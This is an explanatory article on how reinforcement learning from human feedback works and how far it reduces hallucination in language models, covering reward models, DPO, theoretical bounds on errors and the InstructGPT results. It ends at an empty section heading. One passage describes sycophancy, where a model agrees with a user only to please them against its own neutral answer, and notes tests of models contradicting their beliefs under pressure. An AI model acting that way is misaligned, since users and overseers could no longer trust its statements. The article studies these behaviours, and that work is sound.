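# Human feedback in reinforcement learning as a check on wrong model outputs

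## How does human feedback train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they would choose, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers adopted the method mainly to make models follow instructions, but they also hoped it would reduce hallucination, in which a model presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. The OpenAI model InstructGPT made the method standard. The paper that described it, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), puts making up facts first in its list of unintended behaviours.

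The hope is a natural one. A person who spots a false answer can mark it down, and training should then make answers like it rarer. But a rater never adjusts the language model directly. The judgement passes through several stages on its way there and can get lost at any of them, so it helps to follow one question all the way through: who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal? Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of research on hallucination, use it as an example of a question that a model got wrong. The model answered Queen Urraca of Castile. The right answer is Dulce of Barcelona. (Urraca was Afonso's wife, which may explain the slip.)

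### Learning by imitation

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. The resulting model continues the text it is given. Given the question about Afonso, it might continue with a name or with another quiz question, because pages that contain one such question tend to contain more.

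Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model what format its answers should take. Contractors write example answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. Lambert uses another prompt, "The president of the United States in 2006 was", to illustrate the effect of training after the pretraining stage. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to list the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which started from that base and went through the later stages, gave two sentences about Bush and his terms in office. Both models named the right president, so in this instance the later training changed the form of the answer but not the fact.

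After fine-tuning, the model does answer the question about Afonso, though not always in the same way, since it normally draws its answers at random according to their probabilities. Researchers call the model at this point a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each available action a probability. The actions here are answers. Suppose the policy gives Urraca 60% of the time, Dulce 30%, and "I don't know" the remaining 10%. (Nobody measured these figures. They are there for the arithmetic below.)

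### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number for how well an attempt went. In an Atari game the score supplies one, but nobody can write one down for most of what people want from a chatbot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017) instead learned the reward from people's choices. Raters watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a game or a simulated robot and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues then extended it to the broad range of prompts that OpenAI's customers typed in.

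Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. A backflip fits that description much better than a factual question does, because anyone can see whether the robot flipped. A rater who neither knows the answer nor looks it up has little basis for judging the sentence "The mother of Afonso II was Queen Urraca of Castile", because nothing about it looks false.

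Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons by asking labelers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset produced far more than 33,000 comparisons. A labeler who knows some Portuguese history might rank "Dulce" first, "I don't know" second and "Urraca" last.

The reward model is what turns these choices into scores. Developers usually start from a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

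P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

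Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the rater's choice. If the reward model scores Dulce one point above Urraca and the rater chose Dulce, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose Urraca, the penalty is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the scores. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' own example answers had an average score of zero.

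Raters disagree with one another, and their disagreement affects the reward model's scores. The labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some human error in their formula by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This is a sensible way to handle slips and inattention, which add noise to the scores without biasing them, but it does not correct an error that most raters share. If most raters mistake Urraca for the right answer, a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will score Urraca higher.

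### Training against the reward

In the last stage, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected. Ouyang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. What raters knew or failed to notice affects this stage only through the reward model.

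Left to maximise the score alone, the policy would drift towards odd text on which the reward model happens to be wrong. The objective therefore charges for distance from the starting model:

average reward of π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model at the start of the stage, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers y that π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under π₀. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. Stiennon and colleagues include the term to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

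This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) contains a short proof that no policy can do better than π*. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model in this formula as the prior belief and exp(reward/β) as the new evidence.

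Suppose the raters knew the answer to the question about Afonso, and the reward model gave scores of 2 to Dulce, 1 to "I don't know" and 0 to Urraca. With β at 1, the multipliers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dulce rises from 30% to 72%, while "I don't know" falls from 10% to 9% and Urraca from 60% to 19%. Halving β raises Dulce to 92%. Actual training only approximates this, because PPO and related methods optimise stand-ins for the objective (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026), and a network cannot set the probabilities for one question without affecting those for others. Ouyang and colleagues saw their models get worse at some standard language tasks during this stage, an effect known as the alignment tax.

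In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to use the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. Computing Z is infeasible because it means summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. The probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes the logistic function of β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)), and one can fit the policy directly to the raters' choices. When a rater picked Dulce over Urraca, each step of direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the likelihood of the first answer and lowers that of the second, and it does so more strongly the more wrongly the current policy ranks the two. DPO is simpler than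 PPO and takes less computation, and Lambert credits it with roughly 80% or more of the final performance. As a check on errors, it has the same starting point as PPO because it learns from the same comparisons, including the mistakes in them.

### Where the reward comes from in 2025 and 2026

The reward in these formulas doesn't have to come from people. One alternative is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, and Lambert notes that much of what is still called RLHF now works this way. Another is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking an answer against a known solution, a source or a test. For the question about Afonso, the program could return 1 if the answer contains Dulce's name and 0 if it doesn't. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* gives the same solution for human preference and verifiable rewards, with only the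 source of r changed.

Lambert divides the recent history roughly by year. Developers were reproducing the basics in 2023, DPO dominated among open models in 2024, and 2025 brought verifiable rewards and multi-stage recipes. For 2026 he lists agentic training, in which a model works through multi-step tasks. Tülu 3, from late 2024, already combined about a million preference comparisons with a stage of verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. Overall, he describes developers using more computing at every stage and giving verifiable rewards a growing share. His examples are mostly models with published recipes, and the mix of methods in the largest commercial systems is harder to know. Still, human comparisons are now only one part of training among several, so a finding about InstructGPT concerns a much purer case of RLHF than a finding about a 2026 model.

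### Wrong, unsure and dishonest

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes closed-domain hallucination, in which a model departs from a text it was supposed to stick to, from open-domain hallucination, in which it invents claims about the world without reference to a particular text. If a model summarizes a biography of Afonso that never mentions his mother, and the summary names Urraca, the hallucination is closed-domain. Even the correct name, Dulce, would count under the rule Ouyang and colleagues applied, that such an answer should contain nothing absent from the input. Naming Urraca in reply to a question asked without a source text is open-domain. Closed-domain hallucinations are much easier to check, because a rater can compare the summary with the biography line by line. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that there is no clear statistical reason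 why closed-domain errors must occur, since comparison with the source would be enough to filter them out.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so abstaining, as with "I don't know", lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. If one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and another gets 58 right and 12 wrong and abstains on 30, the first has higher accuracy but gives more than three times as many false answers. Zhang and colleagues also class a needless "I don't know" as a fault, which they call under-informativeness and distinguish from hallucination.

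A model is well calibrated when its confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. The policy that puts 60% on Urraca is wrong about Afonso, but it may still be well calibrated if about six in ten of the answers to which it assigns 60% confidence are correct.

A model is honest when what it states matches what it represents as true, whether or not that is true. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes an honest system, which states only what it believes, from a truthful one, which states only what is true, and an undeluded one, which believes only what is true. Whether a language model has beliefs in any full sense is open to dispute. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) work around this by treating the answer a model consistently gives to neutral questions as its belief, then testing whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. Ouyang and colleagues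 (2022) saw no way to infer the beliefs of a black-box model, so they measured truthfulness instead.

A model that names Urraca as the mother, both when asked neutrally and when the question counts, is mistaken but not dishonest. Its answer can also be correct but dishonest. Suppose a user says, correctly, that the mother was Dulce, and the model agrees only because agreement pleases the user, while still answering Urraca to neutral questions. The statement is true but contradicts the model's own representation. This is a case of sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user seems to want to hear at the expense of truth, although here the answer happens to be true. If the user's remark had served as evidence and changed the neutral answer too, agreeing would not have been dishonest. Even a lie need not be false. The most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia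 of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, requires only that the speaker disbelieve the statement and intend someone else to believe it. A reward for correct answers would favour the model's sycophantic answer because it is true.

### What a check on errors requires

Human feedback can remove a false answer only if someone notices the error, the reward reflects it, and a better answer is available to the policy. The formula for the best policy shows what happens when one of these conditions isn't met. The table applies the formula to the question about Afonso, with β = 1 throughout.

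| Situation | Urraca (wrong) | Dulce (right) | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After: raters know the answer | 19% | 72% | 9% |
| After: raters cannot tell the names apart and dislike abstention | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| After: raters know the answer, but the policy started with 89% Urraca, 1% Dulce, 10% "I don't know" | 72% | 6% | 22% |

When raters cannot tell which of the two names is correct, both names earn the same reward (2 in this example, against 0 for abstaining). Training then shifts probability from abstaining to both names, so the wrong answer becomes more likely even though no rater preferred it to the right one.

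Labelers may notice a false statement but still rank the answer by other qualities. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The labelers also marked individual answers for hallucination, but the reward model's training formula does not use these marks. It uses which answer the labelers preferred, and they can prefer a long answer with one false sentence for its other merits. The resulting score covers the whole answer and does not identify the false sentence.

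The last row of the table shows how the policy's starting probabilities limit what it can learn. Reinforcement learning multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. When Dulce starts at 1%, Urraca stays ahead even if the raters know Portuguese history, and much of the probability Urraca loses goes to "I don't know". A smaller β would raise Dulce's probability further, but it would also let the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes more freely. In practice, PPO can also reinforce only answers that the policy produces, and the policy rarely produces an answer with a probability of 1%. Most questions that users ask never appear among the training prompts. For those, the policy needs a general habit, such as abstaining when its probabilities are spread across many answers, and it will learn that habit only if raters reward it.

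## Why do errors go unpunished when a model only imitates text?

The probabilities that reinforcement learning starts from come mostly from pretraining, which minimises a single quantity:

loss = average of −log p̂(x) over the texts x in the training data

Here p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to the text x. Because the model predicts one token at a time, −log p̂(x) is a sum with one term per token, and each term is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The mother of Afonso II was Dulce of Barcelona", and treat each name as one token. The term for "Dulce" is 1.20 if the model gave it a probability of 30%, and 0.11 if the probability was 90%.

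The training loss has no separate term for the wrong name, Urraca. But the probabilities at each position add up to one, so Dulce can't have more than 40% while Urraca has 60%. A training step on this sentence raises Dulce's score and lowers the score of every alternative in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Urraca's score, at 60%, is lowered six times as much as that of an alternative at 10%. If this sentence or similar ones appear often enough in training, the error almost disappears.

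The training step lowers the probability of "Urraca" because the page continues differently, not because the name is false. It also lowers the probability of "the daughter of the Count of Barcelona" for the same reason, though that continuation would be true. If a page wrongly names Urraca as the mother, the step lowers the probability of "Dulce" instead.

Training on text penalizes a wrong answer only indirectly, when the right answer appears in the text. If no page names Afonso's mother, no term in the loss compares Urraca with the correct name. The model still assigns probabilities to possible answers, based on whatever it learned about medieval queens, but training on the same pages would have been identical if Urraca really had been his mother.

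The standard pretraining loss also doesn't cover the model's own sentences. During pretraining the model predicts only existing text, so it doesn't generate the falsehoods it would produce when asked, and they go uncorrected. A page that denies a claim ("Urraca was his wife, not his mother") carries useful information, but for the loss it is just more text to predict, with nothing labeled true or false. Some newer methods add rewards to pretraining, but the standard objective has none.

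### Writing and judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model can learn to write falsehoods even if all its training text is true. Their proof relates writing valid text to judging whether a text is valid.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. The training data come only from V. The judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call "is it valid?", mixes texts from the training distribution half and half with errors picked uniformly at random, and the judge must say which are which. Any language model can serve as the judge. It calls a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and calls it an error otherwise. Theorem 1 then states that

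err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the share of the model's output that is false. On the right, err_iiv is the share of its judgments that are wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold with how often the training distribution produces them.

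The factor of two comes from comparing the judge's mistakes with the model's writing errors. The judge can mistakenly accept an error that lies above the threshold. Each such error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the judging task, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The judge can also reject a valid text that lies below the threshold. If 30% of real text lies there, this adds 15% to the judging error, because real text is only half of that task. A calibrated model must also put about 30% of its output below the threshold. Each text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of that 30% is errors.

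A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. If the date never appears in the data, a model with no other information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so δ is zero and every date is judged invalid. That is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half of the judging task, so err_iiv is 1/2. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

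The argument depends on δ being small. A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because real text contains much more than that phrase. Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining works against such a model. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ. So whenever δ isn't zero, a small adjustment of this kind lowers the loss, and training will make it if the model is flexible enough. A model needs no knowledge to be calibrated in this sense, since one that gives every text the same probability also has a δ of zero.

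### Facts that appear only once

How large the judging error is depends on the subject. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a thousand birthdays give no help with the next one. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues express the bound through the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

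err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Their example is a set of birthdays of which 20% appear exactly once, and they conclude that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction for 364 wrong dates is half a percentage point. The correction for sample size is about 1.5 points at 100 million examples, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of 18% for a calibrated model. At one million examples that correction is nearly 12 points, and the guarantee shrinks to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate when N is large, so there is little room to improve the bound.

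The errors fall on birthdays the model has never seen, not necessarily on those that appear once, since it can memorise those. The birthdays that appear once are used to estimate how common the unseen ones are, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, then about a fifth of the next catches will belong to species new to the collector. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also uses the fact that the model's output cannot depend on the right date when a birthday is absent from the data, so the date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training.

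Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. The theorem already allows any question to have abstentions among its training examples, and it always counts an abstention as valid. But these abstentions reflect what the writers didn't know, which doesn't indicate what the model doesn't know. Suppose texts about obscure people give a birthday 70% of the time and list it as unknown 30% of the time. Given a new name, a calibrated model abstains 30% of the time and invents a date the other 70%.

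The loss can even favor guessing over abstaining. A birthday that appears only once in the training data is new to the model when training reaches it. On such texts, spreading 70% of the probability evenly over the dates and leaving 30% for "I don't know" gives an average penalty of 4.7. Putting 99.9% on "I don't know" gives 9.0, because the penalty is so heavy whenever a date follows.

The theorem assumes error-free data, training questions drawn from the same distribution as the test questions, a single way to write each fact, and right answers that are unrelated to one another. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contain errors or the test questions differ from the training questions. Errors are less likely when right answers are related, because a model can use some facts to guess others. Few facts are as arbitrary as a birthday, and someone who knows the courts of medieval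 Iberia can guess a queen with much better odds than 1 in 365.

A low singleton rate also does not guarantee accuracy. National capitals appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles are mentioned repeatedly too, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They illustrate this kind of failure with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "out of", such a model cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because the "She" or "He" that began the sentence is not one of the two words it uses. It must get at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it is trained on.

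All of this concerns the model as pretraining leaves it. Later training can break the calibration on which the bound depends, and Kalai and colleagues think it should. (They attribute the survival of hallucination after that stage largely to evaluations that give no credit for abstaining.)

### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to example answers. John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, argued in his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that imitating such answers, which he calls behaviour cloning, is not enough to prevent hallucination. Goldberg (2023) wrote out this argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

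If a contractor answers the question about Afonso's mother with "Dulce of Barcelona", the effect depends on what the model has already learned. If it already had that fact, training on the answer teaches it to report what it knows. If it didn't, it may memorise this one answer, which does little to improve its others, or it may learn to name a queen whenever someone asks for a king's mother, whether or not it knows the answer. The contractor can't tell which will happen because nobody knows which facts the model has learned. Writing "I don't know" instead could teach a model that did have the fact to withhold it. Goldberg concludes that questions of knowledge require reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, and an invented one will usually be wrong and score badly.

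One reader objected beneath Goldberg's post that fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, so it might simply add the missing fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it lacks. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They collected 170 answers to each question under ten different prompts and classed the fact as unknown if none was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

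The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen, by more where the share of unknown facts was larger. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to these results:

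accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of dataset known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

For a dataset that is half known and half unknown facts, the line gives an accuracy of about 40.5% once the model has learned the known half and 36.4% once it has also learned the unknown half. The drop was much larger in a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8% between the early stop and the fiftieth pass.

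So fine-tuning can teach a model missing facts but make it lose others it knew. Schulman's argument explains why a model would invent answers it never had, so it doesn't quite predict this loss. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They define hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96%.

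If new facts caused errors by teaching the model to answer regardless of what it knows, the subject of those facts shouldn't matter. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing up to a million places and assigning each to a country. Some had names such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million facts about places with lifelike names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million about places with codes lowered it by 0 to 4. In another test with 10,000 facts, they made the codes gradually more like names, and the loss grew from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. This looks like interference between stored facts, where learning that Bergadena is in Greece leads the model to make mistakes about similar real places, such as Milan.

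Interference is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the outputs of an earlier snapshot of the model, much like the KL term in RLHF. The drop shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. When they fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, the drop from the peak was 7.4 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it. Damage to existing knowledge is therefore a weak reason to prefer reinforcement learning to imitation.

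Schulman's real concern is the questions a model never could answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model learns the same blind guess for all of them, the response that gives the lowest average loss over the unfamiliar examples in its training data. They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, half the unfamiliar questions were labelled B and half C. The model still answered familiar test questions well, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

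They also ran the experiment with "I don't know" as an answer to trivia questions. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained on data that replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", abstained more as familiarity fell. A third model trained on just as many abstentions, but assigned to questions at random, and its rate of abstention didn't depend on familiarity. This fits Schulman's diagnosis and agrees with what Kalai and colleagues proved about pretraining, that abstentions help little unless they match what the model doesn't know.

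The second model, however, learned to abstain by imitation alone, which counts against Goldberg's claim that only reinforcement learning can teach this. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers per question from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones before choosing the labels. They thus checked the model's own answers against the truth, as a reward would, and used the results to write the training examples. This is practical for trivia with known answers, but for a biography, someone would have to write a version that omits exactly what the model doesn't know.

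Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily stop a model from guessing either. Kang and colleagues trained models with PPO on a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also earned −3 and abstained when doing so earned 0. Reward models showed the same weakness as the models they are supposed to correct. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers tended to score unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were wrong.

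### Learning from true statements alone

Goldberg gives a second argument, from learning theory. A learner that receives only correct examples depends on which ones the teacher chooses, while a learner that can propose its own answers and be told when they are wrong can test a mistaken idea directly. Formal study of this difference began with Gold's 1967 work on whether a learner can identify a language from its sentences. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied that theory to hallucination.

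Karbasi and colleagues consider a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. A detector receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time and can check whether the language model can produce a given statement. After a finite time, it must settle on the correct answer to whether the model produces anything false. The researchers prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from its true statements, which no learner can do for most collections of worlds.

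A small example shows the difficulty. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n only the first n statements are true, and in one further world all of them are. The language model can produce every statement. An adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, as it eventually must in case this is world 1. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats the pair until the detector reports a hallucination again, and so on forever. In the end every statement has appeared, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the problem with worlds made up of the multiples of a number. That collection is actually easy, since the smallest number in the list gives the world away.)

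Labelled errors remove the difficulty. If the detector receives every statement in turn, marked true or false, it can check whether the model produces each false one and report a hallucination as soon as it finds one that the model does produce. Any false statement the model can make comes up eventually, so the detector ends up right for every countable collection of worlds.

Karbasi and colleagues take this theorem as theoretical support for RLHF. It supports the use of negative examples, but under conditions that RLHF doesn't meet. The labels in the theorem are always correct and eventually cover every statement, whereas RLHF raters say which of two answers they prefer. Labels from a program that checks facts would work equally well in the theorem. Coverage matters because marking one wrong birthday as false still leaves 364 dates to choose from.

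The theorem is also about detecting false statements, and a model can avoid making them without being able to detect them all. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner given only true examples can eventually produce new true statements and no false ones, as long as the set of true statements belongs to a countable collection of candidate sets. But the learner may have to limit its output to a narrow part of what is true. Negative feedback becomes important when people want a model to answer a broad range of questions accurately.

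### Errors about facts the model knows

Missing and damaged facts don't explain every error. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested whether models go wrong even when they have the facts they need. They wrote 2,925 questions, each asking which of two similar scientists matched a description, with one detail ruling out the wrong answer. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as choices. They also asked each model about the decisive facts separately, in two short questions.

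Without web access, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Across the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, between 36% and 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both short questions correctly, and at most 5.5% came where it had answered both incorrectly. When Hu and colleagues included the two scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

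Knowledge still mattered, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low reasoning setting was wrong 19% of the time when it had both facts and 40% otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that associations common in the training text outweigh the decisive detail, but they couldn't inspect that text. The results contradicted the simplest version of this idea, that models favour the more famous name, because errors were rarer when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The questions forced a choice between two names, so the results can't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

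Feedback is more promising for these errors than for a birthday that appears nowhere, because the model can already reach the right answer. But the feedback has to come from someone who can see the mistake. Hu and colleagues measured how often several automatic detectors ranked a wrong answer from a Llama 3.1 model as more suspect than a right one, where chance is 50%. Detectors that relied on the model's internal states or the consistency of its answers scored 53% to 66%, while one that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 99%.

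## Does training on human feedback reduce hallucination?

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun disagreed publicly about whether human feedback could cure hallucination. Craig Smith reported their dispute in the IEEE Spectrum article *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT’s success*. Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, was confident that the problem would disappear as models learned to anchor their answers in reality, and he expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach them to do so. According to Turing Post's summary, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought repeated human feedback would not be enough because the problem lies in the models' architecture. A few days later, LeCun (2023) praised the article and added that AI systems ultimately need grounding in reality and can't learn from language alone. In *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*, O'Brien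 (2023) reported similar doubts among other experts that August.

Sutskever and LeCun could both be partly right. Feedback could make hallucination much rarer, as Sutskever expects, and still not eliminate it, which would fit LeCun's view that there is a limit to what feedback can fix.

John Schulman was among the people who built the method and had doubts about it. He thought reinforcement learning was an important part of the remedy, but The Decoder reported his complaint that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which of two answers is better and gives little indication of how much better or more correct it is. This is because the gap between two rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula depends on how reliably raters choose one answer over the other. If nine in ten raters make the same choice, the gap that fits their choices is 2.2, whether they are choosing the better worded of two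 true answers or a true answer over a dangerous falsehood.

Diogo Almeida worked on InstructGPT and later created a model called Jev. According to the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻, in *Jev模型创始人：GPT为什么“不知道也要硬答”？*, he thinks RLHF may be why ChatGPT answers when it doesn't know, since people can prefer an answer that sounds right to an admission of ignorance.

### What InstructGPT's labelers measured

Both sides of this debate cite the InstructGPT study. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). At each size, they compared the pretrained model with one version after supervised fine-tuning and another after RLHF. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

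Contractors judged the outputs, rather than the customers who had written the prompts. Most of these contractors had also produced the training data, after passing a screening test of how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they spotted harmful outputs. The researchers also hired a second group who had neither taken the test nor produced training data. They preferred InstructGPT over GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model had not simply learned the first group's preferences.

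Along with an overall score from 1 to 7, the labelers ticked a series of yes-or-no boxes for each answer, and one of these was for hallucination. It applied only to closed-domain tasks. OpenAI released the rates for all three kinds of model in a blog post, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022):

| Model | Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
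|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT, after RLHF | 17.2% | 41.3% |

Ouyang and colleagues themselves report 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. They trained two versions of the final model, one with PPO alone and one that mixed in pretraining text, so the 17.2% and the 21% may come from different versions. The argument about the study is the same with either figure.

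### One study, two baselines

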